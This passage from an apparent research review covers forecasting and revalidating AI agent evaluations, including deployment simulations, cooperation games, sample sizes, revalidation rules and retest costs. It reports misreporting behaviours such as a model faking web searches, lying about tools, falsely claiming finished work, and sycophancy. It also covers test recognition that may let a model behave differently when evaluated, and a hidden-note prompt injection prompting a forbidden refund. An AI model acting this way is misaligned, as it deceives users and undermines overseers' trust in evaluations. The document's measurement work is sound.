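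In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21, the largest error for GPT-5.4. Assuming the rate would stay at 11.0 would have been wrong by a factor of about three.

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing test, Challenging Prompts, which consists of difficult requests that had made earlier models misbehave. In the categories both methods covered, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change for 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so for 7 (54%).

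These percentages are based on only 13 cases, nine of which are retrospective. The two methods gave different verdicts in only five cases, all of which favored the simulation. If the methods were equally good, a result that lopsided would occur about 6% of the time. Three of the five concern extremist content, where Challenging Prompts found no unsafe answers from any of the models and so couldn't predict a direction.

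### Comparison with the previous release

A forecast is useful only if it is more accurate than assuming that each rate will stay the same as in the previous release. For GPT-5.4, the simulation had a lower error than this assumption in 11 of 20 categories, but its average error was not lower (p = 0.66). The simulation did better in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine where it changed by less.

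This result is encouraging because large changes matter most, but nobody knows before release which rates will change. A user could instead act whenever the forecast differs a lot from the old rate. For GPT-5.4, the forecast differed from GPT-5.2's rate by a factor of at least 1.5 in eight categories, and the rate then moved in the predicted direction in five. In the other three, harassment, made-up facts and calculator hacking, the rate rose although the forecast implied a fall.

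A high correlation between forecast and outcome can hide this weakness. Across 60 combinations of category and release, forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some kinds of misbehavior are always far more common than others, so any sensible guess would correlate with the outcome. The simulation's forecasts have a correlation of about 0.88 with the published GPT-5.4 rates, and GPT-5.2's old rates have one of about 0.87. A vendor that validates a battery measuring many dispositions should check whether it predicts changes in each one, instead of computing a single correlation across all of them.

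Some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were also registered after its release. The researchers registered a first set on March 6, 2026, before the release. They later made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The categories, the outcome window and the statistical tests stayed the same. The team therefore made the final forecasts without having seen the outcomes, although some of those outcomes had already occurred.

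The original forecasts had no significant advantage over Challenging Prompts in the comparison of estimated rates (p = 0.13), but the updated ones did (p = 0.006). The researchers then found an error that had made Challenging Prompts look worse than it was. After they corrected it, the p-value was 0.047, which they advise against treating as confirmation. They could report all of this because they had registered each version. A vendor that improves its battery after March should likewise keep the original predictions and report both sets.

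### Where the errors came from

A wrong forecast can mean that users brought different requests to the new model or that the simulation was unrealistic. Williams and colleagues separated these sources with one extra simulation, in which GPT-5.4 answered requests from its own deployment:

- Comparing that simulation with GPT-5.4's real answers shows the error from the simulation itself, since the model and the requests are the same.
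- Comparing it with GPT-5.4's simulated answers to requests from the GPT-5.2 period shows the error from the change in requests.

The simulation caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. If the simulation had been perfectly realistic, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main problem was a difference between how they ran the model in the simulation and how they ran it for real users, which they have since corrected.

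The manufacturer can use the same check. Before it attributes a failed forecast to the market, it can replay past deals with the agent that handled them. If the agent broke 10% of its promises in the real deals but breaks 3% in the replay, the replay is the source of the error.

Agents that use tools are harder to replay realistically, because their next step depends on the state of files, websites and other systems. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 coding sessions of OpenAI employees, another model simulated the tools' responses. It had the original session, a copy of the code from that date, a database of past tool responses and read-only network access. A judge model then compared a real session with a simulated one and tried to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to guessing, compared with 11.6% when the simulating model lacked these resources.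 Replaying a purchasing agent's work would similarly require old price lists, stock levels and supplier messages.

OpenAI now uses such simulations for newer models. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. This result is a forecast, and testing its predictive validity requires comparing it with what GPT-6 Astra later did in real use.

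### Older and public conversations

A replay also depends on how old its conversations are. Williams and colleagues drew theirs from a long period before each release, then found signs that more recent ones would have been better. For a typical category, the rate of misbehavior varied more between weeks of a single deployment than between one release and the next. OpenAI changed the models' system prompts during these periods, so the weekly variation doesn't come only from users. Whatever the cause, a single month of outcomes can be unrepresentative, which is a reason for the vendor to check several periods.

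In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) used much older conversations. They replayed about 100,000 from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, with five newer OpenAI models. Across categories and models, the resulting forecasts had a correlation of 0.65 with real rates, and 95% were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate.

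In the main study, forecasts based on recent private conversations were off by a factor of 1.75 on average, and those based on the public WildChat dataset by a factor of 2.44. The WildChat forecasts also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Outside testers who can't see a developer's private data can therefore still get a rough forecast.

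The public data worked much worse for agent-like behavior. Sheahan and Carroll identified six kinds of misbehavior connected with longer tasks and tools, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished work. Forecast errors for these six were about 37 times as large as for the other categories. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, so it contains few situations where a model could misbehave in these ways. A purchasing agent works with tools over long periods, so public chats would be a poor source of test cases for it.

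Sheahan and Carroll also ranked models from several companies by how often they misbehaved on WildChat. For 11 models, this ranking correlated at 0.97 with one from Petri, an automated audit by Anthropic that uses invented scenarios. But both rankings come from tests, and Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both may reflect a general quality such as following instructions well. The agreement therefore doesn't show that either test predicts serious misbehavior in deployment.

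### Do cooperation games predict deployment?

Deployment simulation samples the behavior of interest directly, in conversations much like those the model will have. Predicting promise-keeping from a game score requires a much bigger inference, and deployment simulation provides no evidence for it. No published study seems to have tested whether AI agents' scores in cooperation games predict their behavior in real deployment. Affonso argues that the dispositions these games measure matter for agents that negotiate contracts and buy supplies, but did not test whether the scores predict what those agents do.

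The study by Kumar and colleagues, which related six games to teamwork on scientific reports, comes closest to checking this. The teams worked on artificial data in a simulated setting, with no time lag between the games and the reports. The study therefore supports a link between games and other tasks at one point in time, but does not show whether the link lasts or extends to deployment.

The relations between game behavior and report writing were also hard to anticipate. In one game, players could take from a shared pool to improve their own work, and models that took more wrote reports that scored worse on all three measures. In another game with a shared pool, models that took more wrote reports that were less accurate but scored higher on quality. A manufacturer that assumed a more cooperative score always predicts better reports would have made some wrong predictions.

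The time between test and behavior can matter even within a day. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models what they intended to do in specific situations, then measured what they did. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the average correlation between stated intentions and behavior was 0.40 across three tasks on risk-taking, honesty and sycophancy (agreeing with others to please them). When they were in separate conversations, the correlation disappeared for sycophancy but remained for honesty and for a fourth task, on implicit bias.

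The difference depended on how stable the behavior was. Models showed nearly the same implicit bias in each conversation, but their sycophancy in one conversation didn't carry over to the next. No test can predict a behavior that depends mostly on the immediate situation. Before looking for a test, the vendor can check whether agents that kept their promises one month also tend to keep them the next.

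A model's ability to recognize tests may also weaken the link between its score and its behavior in deployment. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. It classified all 299 transcripts of a prisoner's dilemma test as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. While playing the game, GPT-5.2 never wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested. These results don't prove that recognition changed how it played, but a replayed negotiation is much less likely than a game to be recognized as a test.

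### How many cases a revalidation needs

Suppose a score had a correlation of 0.5 with promise-keeping last year, and the vendor wants to know whether it has fallen to 0.3. The standard method converts each correlation r into

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) with n independent cases. A correlation of 0.5 becomes 0.549 and one of 0.3 becomes 0.310, a difference of 0.240. If each wave has n different cases, the difference has a standard error of √(2/(n − 3)). As with disposition drift, the true difference has to be 2.8 standard errors for an 80% chance of detection at the 5% level:

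n = 3 + 2 × (2.80 / 0.240)² ≈ 276

The vendor therefore needs about 276 agents in each wave, or 552 in total. With 25 models per wave, as many as Affonso tested, it could reliably detect a drop in the correlation from 0.5 only if it fell to about −0.29 or lower, so it would usually miss a complete loss of validity. With 41 models per wave, the correlation would still have to fall to about −0.09 for the vendor to detect the change reliably.

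A correlation from a small sample is imprecise. If 25 models give a correlation of 0.5, the 95% interval runs from 0.13 to 0.75. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) reports that general capability did not predict how well eight models cooperated on a shared task, with a correlation of 0.16. The 95% interval for that correlation runs from about −0.61 to 0.78, so a strong link in either direction is possible. The study does show that a more capable model can do worse, since OpenAI's o3-mini achieved 50% of the best possible result and the stronger o3 achieved only 17%.

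Often a vendor only needs to know whether validity is still high enough, not whether it has changed, and testing this may take fewer cases. Suppose the test is worth using as long as the correlation is above 0.3. If the true correlation is still 0.5, a one-sided test with about 111 agents in one new wave has an 80% chance of showing that it is above 0.3. As with an equivalence test, the vendor should fix the minimum before it sees the outcomes.

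### Models, deployments or tasks as cases

Few people have access to 276 different models, and counting tasks instead does not solve the problem. Kumar and colleagues analyzed 3,473 combinations of model, task, budget and other conditions, but each model's score on a given game is the same in all of its combinations. They therefore have only 41 cases for testing whether game scores predict results.

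The regression's reported intervals are probably too narrow, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The regression includes six game scores and five other characteristics of each model, but no term for remaining differences between models. If one model writes unusually good reports for some other reason, the regression counts each of that model's many combinations as separate evidence.

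The vendor would face the same problem if it used 25 models in 12 deployments each and gave every deployment its model's score. Its 300 deployments would exceed 276, but if promise-keeping has a correlation of 0.5 between deployments of the same model, they would provide only as much information as about 300/(1 + 11 × 0.5) = 46 independent cases. Adding more deployments of the same models would not raise this number above 50.

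Deployments are more useful for this check if the vendor tests each one with its own instructions, tools and records. Two customers running the same model can then have different scores, and the vendor can check whether the deployment with the higher score keeps more promises. Such a study can show that the score predicts differences between deployments of the same model, but not that it predicts differences between models. A score might predict one well and the other badly, so a customer choosing a new model would still need a study that compares models.

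*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) gives a reason to prefer deployments as the cases to study. It says behavior depends on the model, the software around it (such as prompts, memory and tools) and the context of use, and argues that evidence should come from the level the claim is about. A claim about deployed purchasing agents therefore needs cases that vary in all three. If every agent in a study has the same instructions, the result may not hold for a customer whose agent has different ones.

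The manufacturer has only one agent, so it can't calculate a correlation across agents, but it can compare situations instead. In March, it could test the agent in many invented deals that differ in order size, price pressure and the supplier's record, and use the results to predict which real promises the agent is most likely to break. If these predictions match the promises the agent breaks from April to September, the test predicts this agent's behavior with these suppliers. That may be all the manufacturer needs, but promises to the same supplier aren't independent, and a match for this agent is no evidence that the test would work for its replacement.

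## How long do existing rules and proposals treat a test result as valid?

Once the manufacturer has evidence that the game score predicts kept promises, it has to decide how long to rely on the score. A rule can set an expiry date, or it can require a new test after certain changes (such as a new model version) or when a monitoring system raises an alarm. Employers and prison authorities have more experience with this choice, which they face when they test people.

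### Hiring tests: no fixed period

In the United States, the main text on this question is the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against discrimination at work, adopted them jointly with three other federal bodies. Under the Guidelines, if a hiring test leads an employer to select one race, sex or ethnic group much less often than another, the employer must show that the test is valid, for example by showing that scores predict job performance.

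An employer that has shown a test to be valid needs no further study until the old one "should reasonably be reviewed for currency". The text gives no number of years and says there are "no absolutes" in deciding when a study is outdated. The employer should consider all the circumstances, including how the study validated the test and whether the job or the relevant labor market has changed.

For the purchasing agent, the job corresponds to the deals it handles, and the labor market corresponds to the models the manufacturer could choose from. Under this rule, the need for a new study depends on what has changed, but the list of relevant changes is open-ended. The rule spares employers needless studies, but the employer that would have to pay for a new study is also the first to judge whether it is needed.

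The EEOC guidelines are stricter about evidence from elsewhere. An employer may rely on another firm's study only if people in the two jobs do substantially the same major work and no other difference is likely to affect validity significantly. A test's reputation, its advertising and the number of firms that use it don't count as evidence of validity. By this standard, neither a study of agents that handle refunds nor a vendor's assurance that its test works would show that the test is valid for an agent that buys parts.

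The Guidelines also treat re-measurement and revalidation separately. One section covers giving applicants a reasonable opportunity to retake a test, and another covers reviewing the validity study. A third lets an employer keep using a test without full evidence of validity if the employer already has substantial evidence and is running a study to get the rest. Such a provision would suit the manufacturer, which needs months to collect outcomes. But if the study fails to show validity, the employer can't use the provision as a defense.

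The Guidelines are losing their legal force, for reasons unrelated to how long a study stays valid. In June 2026, the Justice Department concluded that they are unlawful because they encourage employers to take race into account. OPM, the US government's personnel agency, then removed them from its regulations but kept the requirement that hiring practices be job-related. The National Law Review reports that the EEOC planned to finalize the rescission of its part in November 2026, effective January 2027, without changing how other agencies apply the Guidelines.

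### A prison risk tool with a yearly review

The First Step Act, a 2018 US law, instead sets a fixed schedule by requiring the Justice Department to revalidate its prison risk tool every year and publish the results. The tool, called PATTERN, predicts whether people released from federal prison will be arrested again or returned to custody within three years. It adds up points for factors such as age, criminal history and completed programs, with separate scales for men and women and for general and violent reoffending. People it places in the lower risk group can earn more credit toward early release.

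The first review of the First Step Act's risk assessment tool for prisoners, in January 2021, found errors that had been there from the start. The National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) reports that 37 of the tool's 60 item weights changed when the reviewers corrected mistakes in the data behind it. The corrections would have put about 10% of prisoners at a different risk level and moved more than 4% between the groups that determine their credits.

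The scoring sheets also had misprints. One swapped the points for an item between the men's violence scale and the women's general scale. The Bureau of Prisons reassessed 1,745 people because of the misprints. In a separate check, more than 20% of the risk levels that staff had recorded by hand differed from those a program calculated.

Only a review that went back to the original data could find these errors. A list of changes would not have revealed them, because nothing had changed, and an alarm for falling accuracy would probably not have gone off either. The AUC (the probability that someone who reoffended had a higher score than someone who did not) was 0.77 to 0.79 across the four scales in the flawed version and 0.75 to 0.79 in the corrected one. The old weights stayed in use until April 2022, 15 months after the review.

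The reviews also found racial differences in how well the scores predicted reoffending. Among men released in fiscal years 2014 and 2015, the general scale was not significantly less accurate for Black men than for white men. Relative to white men, it overpredicted reoffending by Black men by 2% in the 2016 group and 3% in the 2017 group. Three groups are too few to establish a trend. But the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), which covers people released in fiscal year 2019, still found overprediction for Black, Hispanic and Asian people.

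The overall AUC in that review, 0.745 to 0.776, does not show this. A vendor that revalidates a test of purchasing agents should therefore check each model family separately, because the same cooperation score could correspond to more broken promises in one company's models than in another's.

Even a yearly review can rely on old evidence. The reviewers needed three years of outcomes, so the review published in August 2024 covers people released between October 2018 and September 2019. Because the Bureau began using PATTERN only in January 2020, the reviewers had to calculate these people's scores afterward from prison records. The results therefore can't reflect any effects of using the tool, which might include prisoners taking courses mainly to lower their scores. A test of AI agents could have the same problem if vendors began training agents to do well on it.

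Re-measurement is much quicker. The National Institute of Justice reports that the share of men at the highest level of general risk fell from 32.6% at their first assessment to 23.6% at their last. People whose risk level had fallen reoffended least, and those whose level had risen reoffended most, so the later scores seem to have contained information missing from the first ones.

### What each kind of rule lets through

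The table applies the three kinds of rule to the purchasing agent.

| Rule | Guards best against | Lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | Changes nobody noticed, and errors in the original test | Any change between a test and the next date |
| Listed changes | Announced changes, from the day they happen | Silent updates, and anything missing from the list |
| Detector's alarm | Unannounced changes in whatever the detector tracks | Behavior it doesn't track, slow or rare changes, and errors in the original test |

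If a change is equally likely on any day, a manufacturer that tests once a year will rely on an outdated score for an average of six months before it finds out. A rule that requires a new test after listed changes avoids this delay for a new model version, but a shortage of parts won't trigger a test unless it is on the list. The rule also triggers many tests that find nothing. In Affonso's data, cooperation fell by 20 points from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro but hardly changed from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6, and the version numbers don't indicate which update had the larger effect.

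If the agent has enough interactions, a drift alarm goes off sooner than a yearly re-test would come due, but it only detects changes in what the manufacturer monitors. In the earlier example where the score loses all its validity, a detector that tracks the overall rate of kept promises would not raise an alarm, but one that tracks high scorers separately would, because their rate drops from 90% to 70%.

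All three rules set when to test, but the user must decide what to test. A yearly rerun of the game would miss the same loss of validity. PATTERN's schedule is useful because the law requires a comparison with outcomes rather than new scores.

### R-BED's register of evidence

Guidance from 2011 told US banks to validate a statistical model before use, monitor it, compare its results with outcomes, and document decisions about changes. Regulators replaced this guidance in April 2026. A footnote in the new version excludes generative and agentic AI (Srivastava, 2026, *R-BED*), so a bank that used a purchasing agent would have to look elsewhere for a rule.

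R-BED (Risk-Based Evaluability Design) is Srivastava's own proposal for deciding whether an organization should let an AI system operate. One part of it, the Evidence Validity Register, has an entry for each piece of evidence that supports the decision. An entry includes:

- the claim, the test that supports it, and the uncertainty of the result
- the exact configuration tested, including the model, prompts, tools, permissions and memory
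- the conditions and date of the test, and the person responsible for the entry
- a review date and, optionally, a later expiry date
- the components the evidence depends on, each marked as critical, relevant or peripheral

Each change to a component is classified as a patch (the smallest kind), minor or major. The response depends on the size of the change and the importance of the component.

| Importance of the component | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
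|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

"Review" means a person confirms that the evidence still holds. "Retest" means nobody may use the evidence for new decisions until someone reruns the test, though it can support an existing permission until a set deadline. "Invalid" means the evidence no longer supports the claim, and whoever authorized the system must reconsider the decision. If an entry lists no dependencies, any change larger than a patch leads to a retest, so leaving the list blank doesn't protect old evidence.

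Srivastava illustrates the register with an invented customer-service agent that can issue refunds. One piece of evidence shows that a server blocks refunds above a limit, and its entry in the register marks the model as critical and the prompt as relevant. A patch to the prompt doesn't affect this evidence, a minor model update requires a retest, and a major update invalidates the evidence. Evidence about how quickly staff detect problems doesn't depend on the model, so it remains valid after all three changes.

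For the purchasing agent's game score, the manufacturer should mark the model, the instructions and the memory as critical, because each of them has changed cooperation in experiments. Moving from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro would then trigger a retest even if the manufacturer considered it a minor change. If the manufacturer marked the model as only relevant, it would just ask someone whether the old score still held, and that person would have no way of knowing about the 20-point drop.

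The register has expiry dates as well as listed changes. Srivastava suggests that permission to operate should last at most 90 days for systems that could do serious harm and have weak controls or outdated evidence, and at most a year for low-risk systems. Permission may not extend past the expiry date of any evidence it depends on. These periods are illustrative defaults, and each organization is supposed to set and justify its own.

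R-BED also includes monitoring, and a system can be withdrawn after a completed harm or a failed safeguard test. An alarm from an identity check is harder to fit into the table, because it doesn't distinguish a patch from a major change. A cautious manufacturer could treat every such alarm as at least a minor change, which would require retesting the game score.

Small changes can also add up. If the manufacturer rewords one sentence of the agent's instructions every week, each edit counts as a patch and none requires a retest, but after a year the instructions could be completely different. Srivastava acknowledges that the register doesn't model this and advises organizations to set a limit on cumulative change. One simple way to apply such a limit would be to compare the current instructions with those used in the last test, instead of with last week's.

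A more serious problem for tests of dispositions is that a retest only measures the agent again. The agent can pass and make the entry valid again even if the score no longer predicts behavior. The manufacturer can avoid this by giving the validity study its own entry, with its own review date and dependencies, such as the types of supplier and the mix of models in the study. A new model would then affect both entries, while a shortage of parts might affect only the validity study's entry.

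R-BED's claims cover what a particular system does with its tools and permissions, not only dangerous capabilities, so a cooperation score could have an entry. But Srivastava relies mainly on controls outside the model. After the repair in the refund example, text hidden in a customer's note could still make the agent attempt a forbidden refund, and the system was safer only because the server blocked it. A server can also limit the size of the purchasing agent's orders. Evidence about dispositions matters most where no such control exists. For example, a server can't easily make the agent honor an informal promise.

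Srivastava has not tested whether any of this improves decisions. The refund agent and all its figures are invented, and the only software for the register is a short script that recalculates those figures. The paper lists seven hypotheses for future studies, including whether teams can keep such records at an acceptable cost. Another question is whether a retest would confirm the evidence that the table treats as still valid after an update. A vendor could find out by classifying each update before seeing any results, rerunning the battery every time, and counting how often the scores moved after an update classified as having no effect.

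### Does evidence expire with age?

In *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, Iacono (2026) argues against discounting results for age as a general rule, although R-BED's time limits may suggest that a test result loses value simply by getting older. Despite its title, the paper doesn't estimate a rate of decay. Iacono examines 40 studies of AI models published between July 2025 and July 2026 and distinguishes the age of the model from whether a particular conclusion still holds.

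The newest model in a typical study had been out for 281 days when the study was published. The median was 395 days for the 25 journal articles and 56 days for the 14 preprints. In 35 of the 40 studies, a newer model had already replaced at least one of the models tested, but only three studies clearly repeated any of their tests on a successor. Iacono chose the studies for variety and coded them alone, using an AI model to help find and check them, so these figures don't describe the whole field.

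Iacono didn't rerun any of the 40 studies, so the audit can't show how many of their conclusions had stopped being true. The case against a general discount is therefore an argument, supported by examples, that some results stay reliable much longer than others. One of OpenAI's models solved 33.2% of the problems in a software engineering benchmark and a later one solved 74.9%, so a statement about what AI can do may be badly wrong after a single generation. A finding about how students come to trust AI tools might last much longer.

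Iacono counts refusals and other behavior of deployed systems among the findings most sensitive to a change of model, product or policy. Cooperation scores are probably among them too. Nobody has measured how well those scores predict behavior over time, so their predictive value could last longer than the scores themselves or fade sooner.

Iacono and Srivastava disagree less than it seems. Iacono accepts a review date chosen in advance as one possible reason to update a result, alongside a major new version or a change in tools. Srivastava's review dates prompt someone to check, and an expiry date for a piece of evidence is optional. The difference is that under R-BED, permission to operate expires after at most a year, even if nothing is known to have changed. This limit can be sensible without a theory that results decay with age, because the longer the manufacturer goes without testing,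 the more chances there have been for a change it failed to notice.

The audit also shows that rules based on listed changes can be hard to apply, because only seven of the 40 studies identified the tested model precisely, for example by a dated version name. For the other 33, a reader can't be sure which version produced the result, or tell whether it has since changed. The manufacturer would have the same problem with its own March score if it had recorded only the product's name. Iacono recommends recording the settings, instructions, tools and dates as well as the version, much as R-BED's register does.

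Iacono suggests choosing a small set of revealing cases in advance and running only those on each new model, instead of repeating the whole study after every release. For the purchasing agent, these could be final rounds and rounds just after the other player has defected, where models with similar averages have behaved very differently. Such a check would require few runs but could detect only large changes, because even 70 full games in each wave can reliably detect only a drop of at least about 16 points. Iacono presents the method as an untested proposal and says a study is needed to check whether results on the small set predict the direction and size of the change in a full rerun.

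## When is re-testing worth its cost?

R-BED's default deadlines of 90 days and one year are stricter for more harmful systems, but they don't account for the cost of a test. A manufacturer that sets its own schedule has to compare that cost with what the result could save.

A re-test is worth its cost only if some possible result would lead the manufacturer to act differently, for example by replacing the agent or having an employee approve its promises. The test itself doesn't improve the agent's behavior. Zhang and Esposito prove, in a simple model of a firm with a deployed agent, that an evaluation has no value if repairs can't depend on what it finds, so the firm loses what it paid. A manufacturer gains nothing by testing its agent in October if it can't replace the agent before January and has no other way to limit the damage.

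### What a single result is worth

The value of information is the expected cost of the best decision without a test minus the expected cost with one. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the purchasing agent has started breaking many more promises, which would cost $100,000 over the rest of the year. Having an employee approve every promise would prevent the loss and cost $15,000. Without a test, the manufacturer should pay for approval, because leaving the agent alone has an expected cost of $20,000. With a perfect test, it would pay for approval only if the agent had changed, at an expected cost of $3,000, so the test is worth $12,000.

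A realistic test is worth less than a perfect one. If it detects 80% of changes and reports a change 5% of the time when there is none, the expected cost is $3,000 for approval plus $4,000 for missed changes. That total of $7,000 compares with $15,000 without the test, so the test is worth $8,000. If the chance of a change were 2%, even a perfect test would be worth only $1,700.

A test is also worth less when the precaution is cheap. If approval cost only $1,000, the manufacturer could pay for it without testing. In Zhang and Esposito's example, one of two possible faults is costing a firm 10 units, and each repair costs 1. Knowing which fault is real is worth 5 units to a firm that can make only one repair, but 1 unit to a firm that can make both.

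### The best interval between tests

To choose a schedule, the manufacturer needs three quantities: the cost of a test (c), the number of harmful changes per year (r), and the yearly loss while a change goes unnoticed (L). If it tests every T years, it spends c/T per year on tests. A change is equally likely at any point between two tests, so it goes unnoticed for T/2 years on average and costs LT/2. With r changes per year, the total is

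cost per year = c/T + rLT/2

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest where its derivative, −c/T² + rL/2, is zero:

T = √(2c/(rL))

At this interval the two terms are equal and add up to √(2crL). The interval grows with the square root of the test's cost, so a test that costs four times as much should be run half as often.

Engineers face the same problem with equipment that can fail unnoticed. *Dynamic Inspection Planning for Systems with Individually Repairable Components* (2019) weighs the cost of inspections against the expected downtime between a failure and the next inspection. In quality control, *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) traces such cost models back to Duncan's 1956 work. Fuller versions, such as the one in *Economic Design of Memory-Type Control Charts* (2017), add the costs of false alarms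 and of finding and repairing the cause.

### An example with invented figures

Suppose the purchasing agent makes 1,000 informal promises a year and normally breaks 10% of them. After a harmful change it breaks 30%, and each additional broken promise costs $1,000, so L is $200,000. Harmful changes happen 0.3 times a year, or about once every three years, and a test costs $2,000. All of these figures are invented. The best interval is

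T = √(2 × 2,000 / (0.3 × 200,000)) ≈ 0.258 years, or about 94 days

| Interval | Tests per year | Expected loss per year | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | $24,000 | $2,500 | $26,500 |
| 94 days | $7,750 | $7,750 | $15,500 |
| Six months | $4,000 | $15,000 | $19,000 |
| One year | $2,000 | $30,000 | $32,000 |

If a revalidation study costs $50,000, the same r and L give an interval of about 15 months. In practice, revalidation needs its own values of r and L, because the link between score and behavior may break more or less often than the agent changes. If the study takes four months, each change causes damage for four more months. This delay adds $20,000 a year no matter how often the manufacturer runs the study, so it doesn't affect the best interval.

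Slow repairs have the same effect. If replacing the agent takes 60 days after a bad result, the delay costs about $9,900 a year, and more frequent testing can't reduce that. The firm that Zhang and Esposito studied received new findings about every two weeks but changed its production agent only three times in five months. They suggest that repairs were probably scarcer than information, although a policy of bundling changes into a few releases would produce the same pattern.

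The formula also assumes that the agent will stay in use indefinitely. If the manufacturer has just tested its agent and plans to retire it in H years, one more test halfway through that time saves rLH²/4. That saving exceeds the test's $2,000 cost only if the agent will be in use for at least another 133 days.

### When the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that harmful changes are rare, so it counts the damage from each one separately, even if the agent was already misbehaving. If the agent can only be in a good or a bad state, a more exact calculation gives 97 days instead of 94 for the game, but 18 months instead of 15 for the revalidation study. The error is larger for long intervals because a second change is more likely before the next test.

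The formula also assumes that changes are equally likely on any day, although many come with a new version. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, warns that updating risk models only on a fixed schedule can be too slow when conditions change quickly and wasteful when they don't. The manufacturer can re-test right after every announced change and count only unannounced changes in r. The formula then gives the longest time the manufacturer should wait when it knows of no reason to test sooner.

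The calculation also assumes that a test always detects a harmful change. If each test instead has an independent 80% chance of detecting it, the change goes unnoticed for an average of 0.75T instead of 0.5T. The best interval falls to 77 days, and the yearly cost rises to about $19,000. Testing more often doesn't help with changes the test can't detect at all, such as a loss of predictive validity.

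Finally, the formula treats the loss as constant from the day of the change. Behavior may instead drift gradually, so that the manufacturer's estimate becomes less accurate every week. Zhang and Esposito derive a formula for this case:

h = √(2c/(κq))

Here h is the interval in weeks, q is the variance that drift adds each week, and κ is the weekly loss from each unit of variance. The formula applies when each evaluation's measurement error is small compared with the drift between evaluations. It has the same form as the formula for sudden changes because the expected loss again grows in proportion to the time since the last test.

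Zhang and Esposito didn't know the costs, so they calculated how long an evaluation of their interviewing agent remains informative. After about five weeks, the uncertainty from drift was as large as the biggest change they had seen around a software release. Given the 95% interval for the drift rate, this could take anywhere from one to 21 weeks. The five-week figure is also only a rough guide because the agent's main score had moved in a few steps instead of drifting steadily. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) draws the aging of evidence as a smooth curve too, but notes that the real decline is often abrupt.

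### Errors in the rate and the loss

The manufacturer will rarely know r or L well. Even if it has seen no harmful change in two years, the 95% upper limit for r is about 1.5 per year, five times the value in the example. L is also hard to estimate because it should include only the losses the manufacturer could avoid by responding to the test.

The total cost isn't very sensitive to these errors. If the manufacturer tests at k times the best interval, the total cost is (k + 1/k)/2 times the minimum. An estimate of rL that is wrong by a factor of two makes the interval wrong by a factor of about 1.4 and raises the cost by 6%. An error by a factor of four raises it by 25%, and an error by a factor of ten raises it by 74%.

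These percentages are the same for overestimates and underestimates, but the dollar amounts differ. The table shows the cost of testing every 94 days when rL is actually ten times or one-tenth the manufacturer's estimate of $60,000.

| True value of rL | Best interval | Cost at 94 days | Lowest possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6,000 | 298 days | $8,500 | $4,900 |
| $60,000 | 94 days | $15,500 | $15,500 |
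| $600,000 | 30 days | $85,200 | $49,000 |

Underestimating the risk wastes about $36,000 a year, while overestimating it wastes less than $4,000. A manufacturer that is unsure of rL should therefore use the probability-weighted average of the values it considers possible, not the most likely value. If rL is equally likely to be $15,000 or $240,000, the average is $127,500 and the best interval is about 65 days.

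### What agent evaluations cost

The best current cost figures for games come from *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind and Kaggle study in which 39 models played 147,015 matches across ten games at a total cost of $1.44 million. A match cost about $35 in poker, $2.29 in a coin-collecting game and $0.56 in a bargaining game. Each player took about 20 turns in the coin game and four in the bargaining game, so a ten-round prisoner's dilemma should cost between those two amounts. The roughly 700 games needed to detect a 5-point change in cooperation would then cost between $400 and $1,600. The cost also depends heavily on the model, since the average cost per turn, adjusted for differences between games, ranged from 0.13 to 27.74 cents.

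The cost of tests in which agents carry out longer tasks varies just as widely. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports that a typical run of a customer service benchmark cost $22, while the most expensive run of GAIA, a test of general assistants, cost $2,829. One typical run of each of seven benchmarks cost about $800 in total. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that a single pass over a software benchmark with images cost more than $2,200 for the most expensive of three frontier models.

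Human labor can cost more than the model. The firm that Zhang and Esposito studied paid its reviewers an average of $7,806 a month, or about $3,600 every two weeks, not counting the engineers' time. A manufacturer that considers only the provider's bill will underestimate c and test too often, especially if people have to read transcripts to judge whether the agent kept its word.

Running only part of a test costs less. In *Evaluating More with Less* (2026), using a selected 20% of the tasks in a software benchmark cut the cost of evaluating GPT-5.2 Codex from $225 to $47, and the estimated success rate was off by only 0.8 percentage points. But a subset that ranks agents well may still predict their scores poorly. Ndzomga kept only tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents had solved, which removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. Across the methods tested, the best subsets still ranked agents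 well, but when the agents used unfamiliar supporting software, the subsets explained 65% of the variation in full scores, down from 90%.

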